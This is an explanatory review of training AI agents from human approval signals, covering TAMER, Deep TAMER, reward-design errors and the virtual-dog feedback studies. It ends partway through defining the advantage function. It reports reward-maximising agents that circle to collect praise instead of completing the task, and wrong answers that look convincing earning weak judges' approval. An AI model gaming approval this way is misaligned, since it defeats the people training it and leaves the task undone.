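# Teaching AI agents through approval and disapproval from non-experts

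## What it means to teach by approval

Teaching by approval means training a computer program by watching it act and signaling whether what it did was good or bad. For example, a person might watch a program play an old Atari video game, pressing one key for "good" when its character jumps over a skull and another for "bad" when it runs into the skull. The person writes no code and never touches the game controls. Over time, the program should do more of what the person marked as good and less of what they marked as bad.

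The idea is almost as old as computing. The mathematician Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through reward and punishment signals. A punishment should make the events shortly before it less likely to happen again, and a reward should make the events that led to it more likely. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

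The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of what it does. An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and can change how it acts through learning. The situation is the state (in the game, the picture on the screen), and an action is one of the moves open to the agent, such as "jump". A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting, here the points scored. The agent tries actions, registers the reward that follows, and adjusts its policy to make the total as large as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the quantity to maximise is

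r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

Because total reward matters, an action can be good even if its reward comes much later. A game of checkers may bring no reward until the last move, and the agent then has to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit, a problem called credit assignment. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines a related term, the advantage of an action, as the gain from taking that action compared with what the agent would do on average in that state. If the agent can expect another 10 points on average and another 12 if it jumps, jumping has an advantage of 2.

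An approval signal, whether a key press, a thumbs up or a number on a scale, looks much like a reward, and some systems treat it as one, but it comes from a person who can look ahead. Knox, Fasel and Stone had built TAMER, an early system for teaching agents by approval. Their paper *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009) gives the example of a trainer who objects to a checkers move that loses no piece now but will lose the game later. That trainer has already done much of the credit assignment. This helps because agents that start from scratch often need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of trials, and a robotic car cannot attempt a mountain road a thousand times.

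### What the other ways of teaching demand

The standard way to tell an agent what to do is to write a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to whatever may happen. Whoever writes it must express the whole task in numbers and foresee what an agent will do to maximise them. Specialists often get it wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to write a reward function for an agent in a tiny grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many of 200 time steps as possible free of hunger. The function needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53% of the experts wrote one that failed to encode the task. If the reward for not being thirsty is too high, for instance, the agent stands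 at the water and drinks for ever. The experts tended to treat the reward as a verdict on each action, in effect using it to signal approval, whereas the algorithm adds the rewards up.

People without AI expertise can also specify rewards correctly some of the time. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked 15 people recruited online to specify rewards for three simple robot tasks. 53% of the answers were wrong, as were about a third in two small follow-ups with altered materials. The tasks differ too much from the grid world for the matching 53% to be meaningful. Participants did no worse at specifying rewards than at listing goals for the robot, though rewards took them about 1.8 times as long and felt harder. The tasks were small and fully predictable, and Rani and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the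 Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself.

In demonstration, the teacher provides an example instead of a formula. The teacher steers the agent by remote control, or moves the robot's arm by hand, and the agent learns to copy. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish demonstration from other teaching signals because the teacher has to carry out the task. Knox and colleagues mention tasks where this is impractical, such as helicopter piloting, where only an expert can control the machine, and groups of robots with more moving parts than a simple interface can handle. Even where ordinary people can manage the controls, their examples may be poor. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) reports 40 demonstrations collected from non-experts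 in a public space, who had a robot add topping to ice cream. The recordings contain remote-control mistakes and people trying things out, and an agent that copies the recordings faithfully will reproduce both.

Advice means telling the agent what to do, such as to jump when the skull comes close. The teacher need not perform the task, but must know the right action and put it in a form the agent can use. In 2009 that form was often a programming language, which shut out most people. Language models have since made this much less of a problem. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, use them to turn written comments into labels for individual states. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train language models on written critiques of their answers. They place critiques between scores and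 demonstrations, because a critique can locate an error or suggest a fix but takes less work to produce than a full solution. With ordinary training, the models got better at revising an answer after criticism, but their first attempts barely improved. One remedy was to train the model to give the revised answer straight away.

Teaching by approval requires less of the teacher than any of these. The teacher only has to recognise good behaviour and press a key. Knox and colleagues appeal to the saying that "everyone's a critic", and argue that judging takes less mental effort than steering. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but whose comments still help. As some experimental support for the comparison, they cite work by Warnell and colleagues in which agents trained on human feedback outperformed their trainers. However, approval gives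 the agent little detail, because pressing the "bad" key identifies neither the mistake nor the better action.

Teaching by approval depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and note that it can fail when the agent's whole output is a yes or a no, since checking the answer can be as hard as working it out. The assumption usually holds again if the agent also explains its answer, because people find it easier to follow an explanation than to come up with one.

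### Who counts as a non-expert

Researchers use the word "non-expert" for people who lack different kinds of knowledge or skill. A trainer may know nothing about machine learning but play the game very well. Another may play badly but still see at once that the character has hit a skull. Someone who asks a chatbot for a mathematical proof may not know whether it is right.

A teacher's ignorance of machine learning does little harm, because pressing a key doesn't require any knowledge of it. Being unable to do the task also does little harm, as long as judging the result really is easier. Being unable to judge the result is far more serious, because judging is the teacher's only job. The agent still learns from the teacher's signals, but a wrong answer that looks convincing gets the same key press as a correct one. Collecting more judgements does not solve this, because random slips average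 out over many labels but mistakes that most judges share remain.

The problem grows as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls it a central challenge to get reliable reward from supervisors less capable than the system they supervise. It cites experiments by Engels and colleagues in which every oversight method they tested succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Expertise helps only up to a point. According to *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists now work in such narrow fields that some tasks are beyond any one of them.

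Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, use "non-expert" in this strict sense, for a person who can neither do the task nor oversee the model without help. In their example, a user asks for a website in plain language. Such a user often cannot state everything the site needs (a specification gap) and cannot check the finished product (a verification gap). Zhou and colleagues break the job into small questions, which the user answers by choosing or ranking options or by replying "don't know" or "don't care". With this method, the requirements document that GPT-5 wrote met 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 50% after ordinary conversation. A language model played the user in that comparison, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well real people would do. It does suggest that some judgements that are too hard to make all at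 once become manageable when split into smaller ones.

### The comparison with animal training

Teaching an agent by approval resembles training an animal. Knox and colleagues call it "shaping", the animal trainers' word for rewarding successively better approximations of the target behaviour. To teach a dog to touch a circle high on a wall, the trainer first rewards it for approaching the wall, then only for touching the wall, and then only for touching it higher up. Many trainers use a clicker, a small device whose sound the animal has learned to associate with food, because they can click immediately but need time to deliver a treat. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* cites a study in which rats that received an immediate signal learned a task in about 20 trials, while rats whose reward came five seconds late needed a median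 of 580. People who train agents also give delayed feedback. Knox and colleagues put the minimum human reaction time at about 0.3 seconds, so if an agent acts ten times a second, the trainer's key press comes at least three actions late.

The analogy is too favorable to untrained teachers, however, because many animal trainers are professionals and much of the result is due to their skill. A clicker brings little benefit without precise timing, as *Training pet dogs for eye-tracking and awake fMRI* explains, and professional trainers can be just as accurate by other means. Timing is hard to perfect even in a research setting. In *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* (2025), the click came on average one second after the correct response. *The click is not the trick* gives the example of dogs that learned to drive a car through clicker training, but it found no evidence that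 other reinforcement methods would have done worse. These findings are limited evidence of what a person with no training experience can get a computer program to do.

Animals also have abilities and behaviours that no trainer taught them. A detection dog can already smell, but has to learn to report what it smells. At the IQ Zoo, a show of trained animals, the acts were seldom new behaviours, according to the University of Central Arkansas's *Evolutionary Influences*. The "dancing" chicken was scratching as it would for food, and the duck that "played" the guitar was dabbling over the strings. Instinct can also interfere with training. Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, coined the term "instinctive drift" for the tendency of trained animals to slip back into innate behaviour. In their experiment described in JoVE's *Instinctive drift*, a raccoon learned to put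 two coins in a container for food, then began rubbing the coins together instead, as raccoons do with food.

An agent that starts from scratch has no instincts of either sort. It must learn from the pixels on the screen that a skull is an object, and the trainer's key presses may be its only guide to what matters. A language model is more like the dog. Engineers have already trained it on enormous amounts of text before people rate its answers, so approval mostly selects among things it can already do.

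### How much one signal can carry

Information theory gives a rough measure of what a key press is worth. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two keys therefore carries at most one bit, and usually less. If the trainer approves of a fraction p of the agent's actions, and nothing else helps to predict the verdict, each signal carries on average

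H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is one half and falls to 0.47 when p is 0.9, so a trainer who approves of nearly everything conveys little with each press. Errors cost information as well. A trainer who hits the wrong key one time in ten delivers at most 0.53 bits per press.

A finer scale helps in principle, because a rating from 1 to 10 could carry up to 3.3 bits, but people do not use such scales consistently. In the robot reaching task of *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), ratings from non-experts produced better models than good-or-bad signals once the researchers had rescaled the numbers statistically.

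Turing wrote in 1950 that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" was a blow. He concluded that the teacher needs other channels, such as a language for giving orders.

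Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰) if the learner already has a list of candidates. Singling out a policy is much harder. A game with only 1,000 states and two possible actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different policies, and a trainer who settled every state separately would need to give 1,000 signals without an error. Real games have vastly more states, so the agent has to generalise from the few situations that people judge to the rest.

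The other difficulty is the amount of behaviour to judge. An agent that acts ten times a second takes about six million actions in a week. A trainer who judged one action every second would need 1,680 hours to judge them all, or 42 working weeks of 40 hours. A week of play is a reasonable assumption, since Leike and colleagues mention weeks of real time for learning a single Atari game. They conclude that feedback on every interaction is usually impractical. The labelling bottleneck is the limit that the amount, cost or quality of human judgements sets on training.

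The shortage takes a different form with language models, where an attempt at a problem may run to thousands of words and, as Song and colleagues point out, standard training attaches one bit of reward or preference to all of it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) calls a single score like this an information bottleneck, because it shows that an attempt failed but not what went wrong.

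One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to have people compare whole stretches of behaviour, and then to train a reward model, a second program that predicts their judgements and is used in place of them. Zhang and colleagues report that, with comparisons, people may need to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. This small number of human judgements, including any errors in them, then shapes a very large amount of behaviour.

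Anyone who wants to train an agent this way therefore needs to find out whether their particular teachers can recognise good behaviour in the task at hand. They also need to know how good the teachers' feedback is, given that people react late, make mistakes and change their standards, and how much labelling, time and money it takes to collect enough of it.

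## The TAMER experiments: lay trainers teach Tetris and Mountain Car

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Its trainers pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. Knox and Stone (2008) tested it on Tetris in *TAMER*. Knox and Stone (2009) added Mountain Car in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a simulated car sits between two steep hills and must rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. In both tasks, the agent's only feedback was the key presses of a person watching the screen, with no reward from the task itself. Some of the trainers could not program.

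A TAMER agent learns to predict what the trainer would signal and uses that prediction to choose its actions. Earlier systems instead passed people's signals to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as reward. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, for example, the agent added the trainer's signals to the reward from the task and tried to maximise the total over time.

### How the agent learns from key presses

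Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has an internal standard, H(s, a), which assigns a number to every action a in every state s. The number is high if the trainer would approve and low if the trainer would object. The agent has no access to H, so it builds an estimate, written Ĥ(s, a), and repeats the following steps:

1. Check whether the trainer has sent a signal since the last time step.
2. If so, subtract the predicted signal from the actual one, and adjust the model to make this error smaller.
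3. Observe the new state and predict the trainer's signal for each available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

The agent does not learn from a step if the trainer presses nothing. Knox and Stone chose not to treat silence as neutral feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or left the room satisfied. After the trainer leaves, the agent continues to act on the model it has.

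The agent considers only the next signal, which in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0, as Knox, Stone and Breazeal point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. This would be useless with the usual reward for Mountain Car. The car loses one point at every time step until it reaches the top, so the next reward gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

It can work with a human trainer because the trainer looks ahead. A person who sees the car roll backward up the left-hand hill can recognise that it is gaining height for a run at the right-hand one, and can approve at once. The signal is delayed only by the time the person takes to judge and press the key. Knox and Stone therefore argue that an attentive trainer removes most of the credit assignment problem. The agent has to search only the last second or so, rather than its whole history, for the action that deserves the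 credit. Each signal becomes a label on recent behaviour, and learning from labelled examples (supervised learning) is a much easier problem.

The argument holds only if the trainer knows which actions lead to success. Knox and Stone say the method may need changes where the trainer cannot see some of the behaviour or where its results are delayed. Ignoring future signals also gives the trainer more work, because they have to convey the right action for every kind of situation. An agent that added up future signals could learn from approval for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone later built such an agent, which succeeded in a grid world of 30 states but needed further work for larger tasks.

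TAMER agents usually do not try actions at random. If the trainer keeps objecting to an action, the agent predicts less and less approval for it until another action has a higher prediction, and then tries that one. If the trainer does not know that a better action exists, the agent may never try it. Even when its predictions are inaccurate, the agent behaves exactly as if it knew the trainer's standard, as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order as H.

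### Splitting one key press among several actions

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could react to each placement. The Mountain Car agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and by the time a key press arrived, it had already done something else. Knox and Stone handled this by estimating how likely each recent action was to be the one the trainer meant. They started from an assumed probability density f for the trainer's delay. An action that began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it receives the credit

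cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

which is the probability that the delay falls within that interval. The credits for all recent actions add up to 1.

For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density over this range is 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second. If the key press comes just as a time step ends, the last four steps receive these credits:

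| Time before the key press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest step receives nothing, because Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond in under 0.2 seconds.

The agent then uses the credits to update its model. Knox and Stone used a linear model, which describes the situation and action as a set of numbers (features), multiplies each by an adjustable weight, and adds up the results. Their features covered many combinations of position and speed, but two invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. The "with" feature is 1 if the car pushes in the direction it is already rolling, and 0 otherwise. The "against" feature is 1 if it pushes the other way, and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0. Suppose the car pushed against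 its motion in the oldest of the four steps, with it in the next two, and against it in the latest. The trainer now presses "good", which counts as +1.

- The credited features are 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 for "with" and 0 + 0.375 = 0.375 for "against".
- The model predicted 0 × 0.625 + 0 × 0.375 = 0, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1.
- With a step size of 0.1, the "with" weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.625 to 0.0625, and the "against" weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.375 to 0.0375.

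After one key press, the agent correctly prefers to push in the direction it is moving, although its predictions for both pushes are still far below 1. The prediction for the wrong push also rose, because that push may have been what the trainer liked. Further signals have to widen the gap between the two predictions.

How well this works depends on the assumed delays, and researchers have chosen different ones. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for a robot. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the distribution with a single fixed delay for each task. Some allowance for delay seems necessary. In the simulations in *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018), feedback could make learning worse if the agent treated late signals as immediate, but a rough estimate of the delays was good enough even when its details were wrong. The exact width of the window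 may matter less. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) reports success rates of 69%, 71% and 76% on one task with windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, but results varied far more between runs than between windows.

### Sixty-six lines by the third game of Tetris

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. For each task, at least a quarter of the trainers did not know how to program. Five of the Tetris trainers were well versed in AI, and the other four had no computer science background. The experimenters read instructions aloud and asked the trainers to get the highest score they could, but told them nothing about how the agent learned or what it could observe. Each Tetris trainer practised on two agents before training the one that counted toward the results.

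The agent's design helped the trainers considerably. The agent picked each piece's final position from a list of legal ones, whereas human players have to steer and rotate the piece as it falls. It also received the board as 22 numbers that other researchers had devised for Tetris, including the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). It predicted the trainer's signal from how a placement would change these numbers. If a piece covered a gap and the trainer pressed "bad", the agent could lower its weight for holes, and the lesson then applied to every board. The trainers therefore had to teach the agent only how much each number mattered, because experts had already chosen the numbers.

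With this help, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
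| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two are policy search methods, which play many games with different settings of the agent's weights and keep the settings that score best. They learned nothing in their first 500 games, but their best agents eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as the human-trained ones.

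The early lead is large, but the figure of 65.89 is rough. It is an average of nine games, one per trainer, and luck plays a large part in Tetris because the pieces arrive at random. One agent later cleared 809 lines in a single game, which adds about 90 lines to a nine-game average. The table also leaves out a version of the relational method that reached about 42 lines by its third game. Its developers discarded it because it had lost its skill by the fifth game and never recovered.

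Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. Feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell steeply, even though the games remained about as long. Once feedback stopped, the agents played with a fixed policy, and their scores changed only by chance. The trainers' early stopping also weakens the claim that TAMER's Tetris agents, unlike many others, did not lose their skill with further training. Knox and Stone note that the evidence for this claim comes from training by one of the two, since the participants usually stopped too soon to test it.

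### Mountain Car with nineteen trainers

Each Mountain Car trainer trained three agents for 20 attempts each, and Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice. They compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same kind of linear model. One version was tuned to perform best over the first 3 attempts, and the other over the first 20. On average, the human-trained agents reached the goal faster than the version tuned for 3 attempts throughout. They beat the version tuned for 20 for the first five attempts, after which the two were about equal. Over all 20 attempts, the human-trained agents spent less time getting up the hill than either version of Sarsa(λ).

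This advantage is smaller than the one in Tetris, but the comparison was demanding. Knox and Stone had tuned Sarsa(λ) over at least fifty rounds, and its results exclude the practice used for tuning.

Agents trained by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. Technical training does not seem to explain the difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. Four people are too few to show that the groups are equal, and Knox and Stone declined to draw conclusions from the similar split in Tetris. The result does show that a person can train a working agent without knowing how it learns.

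### Why the agents started fast and stopped early

TAMER agents learn quickly at first because the trainer can foresee where a move will lead. A trainer can object to the first bad placement in Tetris, while an agent that learns from the score must first clear some lines by accident.

The low ceiling is harder to explain. Knox and Stone suspect the learning rule, which changed the weights slightly after each signal and never reused old data. Other agents that learn this way have also done badly at Tetris. They also suggest that a weighted sum of 22 numbers may be enough to pick good placements but too simple to predict a person's approval. The features alone cannot explain the ceiling, since some of the policy search methods used a similar weighted sum and cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

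The trainers are another possible cause. A person can easily see that a placement leaves a hole, but may be unable to tell which of two tidy placements will turn out better 200 pieces later. The agent can only learn distinctions that its trainer makes. Trainers may also raise their standards as the agent improves, and by the third game stop approving placements they approved in the first. Knox and Stone expected this and chose a learning method that gives more weight to recent signals, but did not test whether it happened. Every agent in the study used the same learning rule and had a human trainer, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

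### Adding a coded reward

An agent can learn from both human feedback and a coded reward function when someone has already written one that captures the task. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) describe human signals as rich in information but flawed. They consider a coded reward flawless because it defines success, though it carries little information. They named the combination TAMER+RL and compared eight ways of doing it in Mountain Car. In each case, a person first trained a TAMER agent, and a Sarsa(λ) agent then practised for 500 attempts with help from the saved model Ĥ. They used two such models, one from the best of the nineteen trainers and one from a trainer ranked in the middle.

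Sarsa(λ) keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. In the most effective combination, the agent chose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a)

where w is a weight that shrank by 2% after every attempt. After 100 attempts it had fallen to about 13% of its starting value, and by the last 100 it was practically zero. The trainer's model thus influenced what the agent tried early on and then left the decisions to the coded reward. This beat Sarsa(λ) alone both in total reward and in final performance. Most of the successful combinations even did better after 500 attempts than Sarsa(λ) did after 1,000.

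Two other methods with a fading influence also worked well. One added the predicted approval to the reward, and the other let the TAMER agent choose the action some of the time. Giving the agent Ĥ as an extra feature made it worse than Sarsa(λ) alone. Most of the gains appeared only when the starting values of Q were low, because very high values made every action lose value when the agent tried it. The actions recommended by the trainer's model therefore lost value first, and the agent came to rate the untried ones higher.

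One of the weaker methods used Ĥ to judge how good each state was, regardless of the action taken, and had little effect. Knox and Stone infer that the trainers' signals carried information mostly about which action was better in a given state, and little about which states were better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about which states are better.

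### Deep TAMER learns from the screen

The original agents relied on features that experts had chosen, which is impractical when nobody knows the right features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network that takes the screen image as input, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling.

A network that reads images has many adjustable parameters, but a person supplies few labels. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the network before any person was involved. This part, the encoder, compressed the two latest game images, each 160 by 160 pixels, from 51,200 numbers into 100. A second network, the decoder, tried to reconstruct the images from those 100 numbers, which therefore had to preserve most of what was on the screen. Both networks trained on screens from a game played at random. The encoder's 76,035 parameters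 then stayed fixed. The trainer's signals had to set only the small network that turned the 100 numbers into a prediction for each action, which had roughly 2,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes.

The agent also learned from each signal more than once. It stored every signal, together with the actions the signal might refer to, in a feedback replay buffer. It updated its model immediately when a new signal arrived, about every 25 time steps, and also updated it every 10 steps using a random sample of stored signals. In 100 steps, the agent made about 14 updates while the trainer pressed a key about 4 times.

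They assumed a delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds, a much wider range than in Mountain Car. A 15-minute session produced about 1,000 signals, so the agent must have acted nearly 30 times a second, and each key press applied to around 100 actions. Deep TAMER also used the credits differently. The original method compared the signal with one weighted average of the predictions for all the candidate actions. In the two-feature example above, weights of 1.6 for "with" and 0 for "against" would fit the key press perfectly, because 0.625 × 1.6 = 1. Deep TAMER compared the signal with each action's prediction separately and gave more weight to the actions the trainer was more likely to be judging. Warnell and colleagues thought this better matched a trainer who has a single action in mind.

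Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after an earlier session with a different agent. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own Bowling scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. However, each trainer's own score came from only two games. The original TAMER, given the same images, failed to learn a useful policy in 15 minutes, probably because its linear model could not extract useful features from raw pixels.

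Warnell and colleagues also compared the agents with deep reinforcement learning, which learned from the game's points. Several such methods had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training. By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, including Bowling, without a trainer, though it needed vastly more play. Bowling also suits human feedback unusually well, because points are rare, which makes learning from the score slow, but anyone can see within seconds whether a throw was good. The method may perform differently on tasks where success takes longer to recognise.

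### What later researchers took from TAMER

Knox, Stone and Breazeal also used TAMER to teach a physical robot, Nexi, five different behaviours, such as approaching an object or turning away from it, by changing only the feedback. The first took 27 minutes of active training and the others between 5 and 10. Knox was the only trainer, so the experiment didn't test whether lay people could do the same. He failed repeatedly at first, mostly because the robot's sensors lost track of the object without his knowing. Adding an audible alarm solved the problem.

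DQN-TAMER combined Deep TAMER with a deep reinforcement learning algorithm and, as in TAMER+RL, gradually reduced the trainer's influence. Its main tests used small grid worlds and simulated trainers. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) questions how well such simulations represent real people. Researchers still use TAMER itself to study how people teach robots, as in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025).

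TAMER's most lasting idea is that a learned model of human judgement can stand in for the human. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, credit TAMER with learning such a model, but in much simpler settings where an agent could find a good policy relatively quickly. The systems they wanted to train needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a trainer could watch.

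## What people mean by "good" and "bad": the virtual dog experiment and COACH

TAMER agents consider only the trainer's next signal. An agent that adds up future approval, as reinforcement learning agents do with reward, may find a loop of actions that earns more praise than finishing the task. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. Whether people create such loops depends on whether they mean "good" as a reward for the agent to accumulate or as a comment that the action was correct.

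### Praise that never leads home

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a small task that separates the two meanings. A virtual dog starts in the lower left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles and should walk up two tiles, then right two, to reach a house in the upper right corner. The four tiles at the lower right are a garden, which the dog must stay out of.

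Suppose the teacher praises every correct move (+0.5) and scolds every wrong one (−0.5). A dog that walks straight home gets four praises, worth 2, and the day ends. But it could also walk up, up and right, then return to the start down through the garden. It would get three praises on the path, two scoldings in the garden and a fourth praise for leaving it, a net gain of 1 that it can repeat as often as it likes. If the dog wants as much praise as possible and is willing to wait for it, it should keep circling. The same feedback teaches it the way home if it takes praise as a comment on each move.

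Ho and colleagues recruited 39 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged 24 moves, each by a different dog, covering every possible step on the grid. They used a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The ratings for the six moves of the loop added up to a positive total for 36 of the 39 people, and the average total was +1.20. They did not think scolding would put the dog off, since 35 of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

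The slider's wording could have mattered, because a treat is more like a reward and "good dog" is more like a comment. In a longer series of experiments, published in 2019 as *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave 40 people a scale of purely physical responses and another 40 a scale of purely verbal ones. The results were almost identical, with 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group producing at least one loop.

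People taught in different ways. Fifteen of the original 39 approved of correct moves and disapproved of the rest. Another 16 approved of any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they probably understood the task. Their feedback would cause trouble even for an agent that considers only the next signal, because walking backward along the path earns as much approval as walking forward.

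### Teachers who did not change their feedback

People might stop creating loops once they saw a learner exploit them. Ho and colleagues tested this with 540 people, who trained simulated dogs or children that actually learned from the feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms were designed to maximise reward. The other two treated each response as evidence about what the teacher wanted, and weighted every possible policy for the grid (2,592 in one version) by how well it fitted the feedback.

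People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they could reliably teach the whole task only to those that treated feedback as evidence. The reward maximisers often walked back and forth collecting praise, and the better they were at maximising reward, the less well they tended to learn the task.

The reward maximisers could be taught. A simulated teacher succeeded with all six algorithms by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps into the garden or back along the path. The human teachers did not move toward this strategy. They praised the intermediate steps about as much whether or not the learner was exploiting the praise. In one version, they gave slightly more praise to learners that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

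This is strong evidence that people's first instinct is to comment, but weaker evidence that they cannot learn to do otherwise, because training lasted ten simulated days of at most ten steps each. The learners were also presented as dogs or children, and people may treat a robot differently. Sarin, Ho and colleagues' *Punishment*, a related study of punishment between people, found that people expect a punishment that does the offender no harm to work as well as a harmful one if it sends a message.

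Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make the mistake of creating reward loops. TAMER avoids most of these loops by ignoring future approval.

### The same step judged after bad, middling and good behaviour

If people use approval to comment on an action, they judge that action against some standard. TAMER assumes that this standard does not depend on what the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption online with another virtual dog.

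The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. There were three ways to behave:

- A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles.
- An "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour.
- A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

MacGlashan and colleagues told each participant how good their dog already was and showed examples of all three behaviours. Each dog then made three walks, behaving as described on the first two and taking the detour on the third. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. The first step of the third walk was therefore the same for everyone, and only the dog's history differed.

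| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to approve of the detour when it was an improvement and to object otherwise. These ratings would seem contradictory if interpreted by an agent designed around a fixed standard. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent because it depends on the agent's current policy.

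The ratings varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points, and the positive average after bad behaviour was only just statistically significant. The difference between bad behaviour and the other two was clearer. Telling participants the dog's history also drew their attention to it, whereas a trainer who sees an agent for the first time has to work that history out.

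People seem able to judge how well an agent behaves, but they may be worse at judging whether it has just improved. In the 2019 experiments, participants watched one dog improve over several days and rated its ability after each day. Ho and colleagues report that these ratings correlated at about 0.95 with the dog's true ability, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants' ratings of how much the dog had improved since the day before correlated at only 0.44 with its actual improvement.

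### Feedback as an advantage

The advantage of an action gives this kind of comparison a precise form:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

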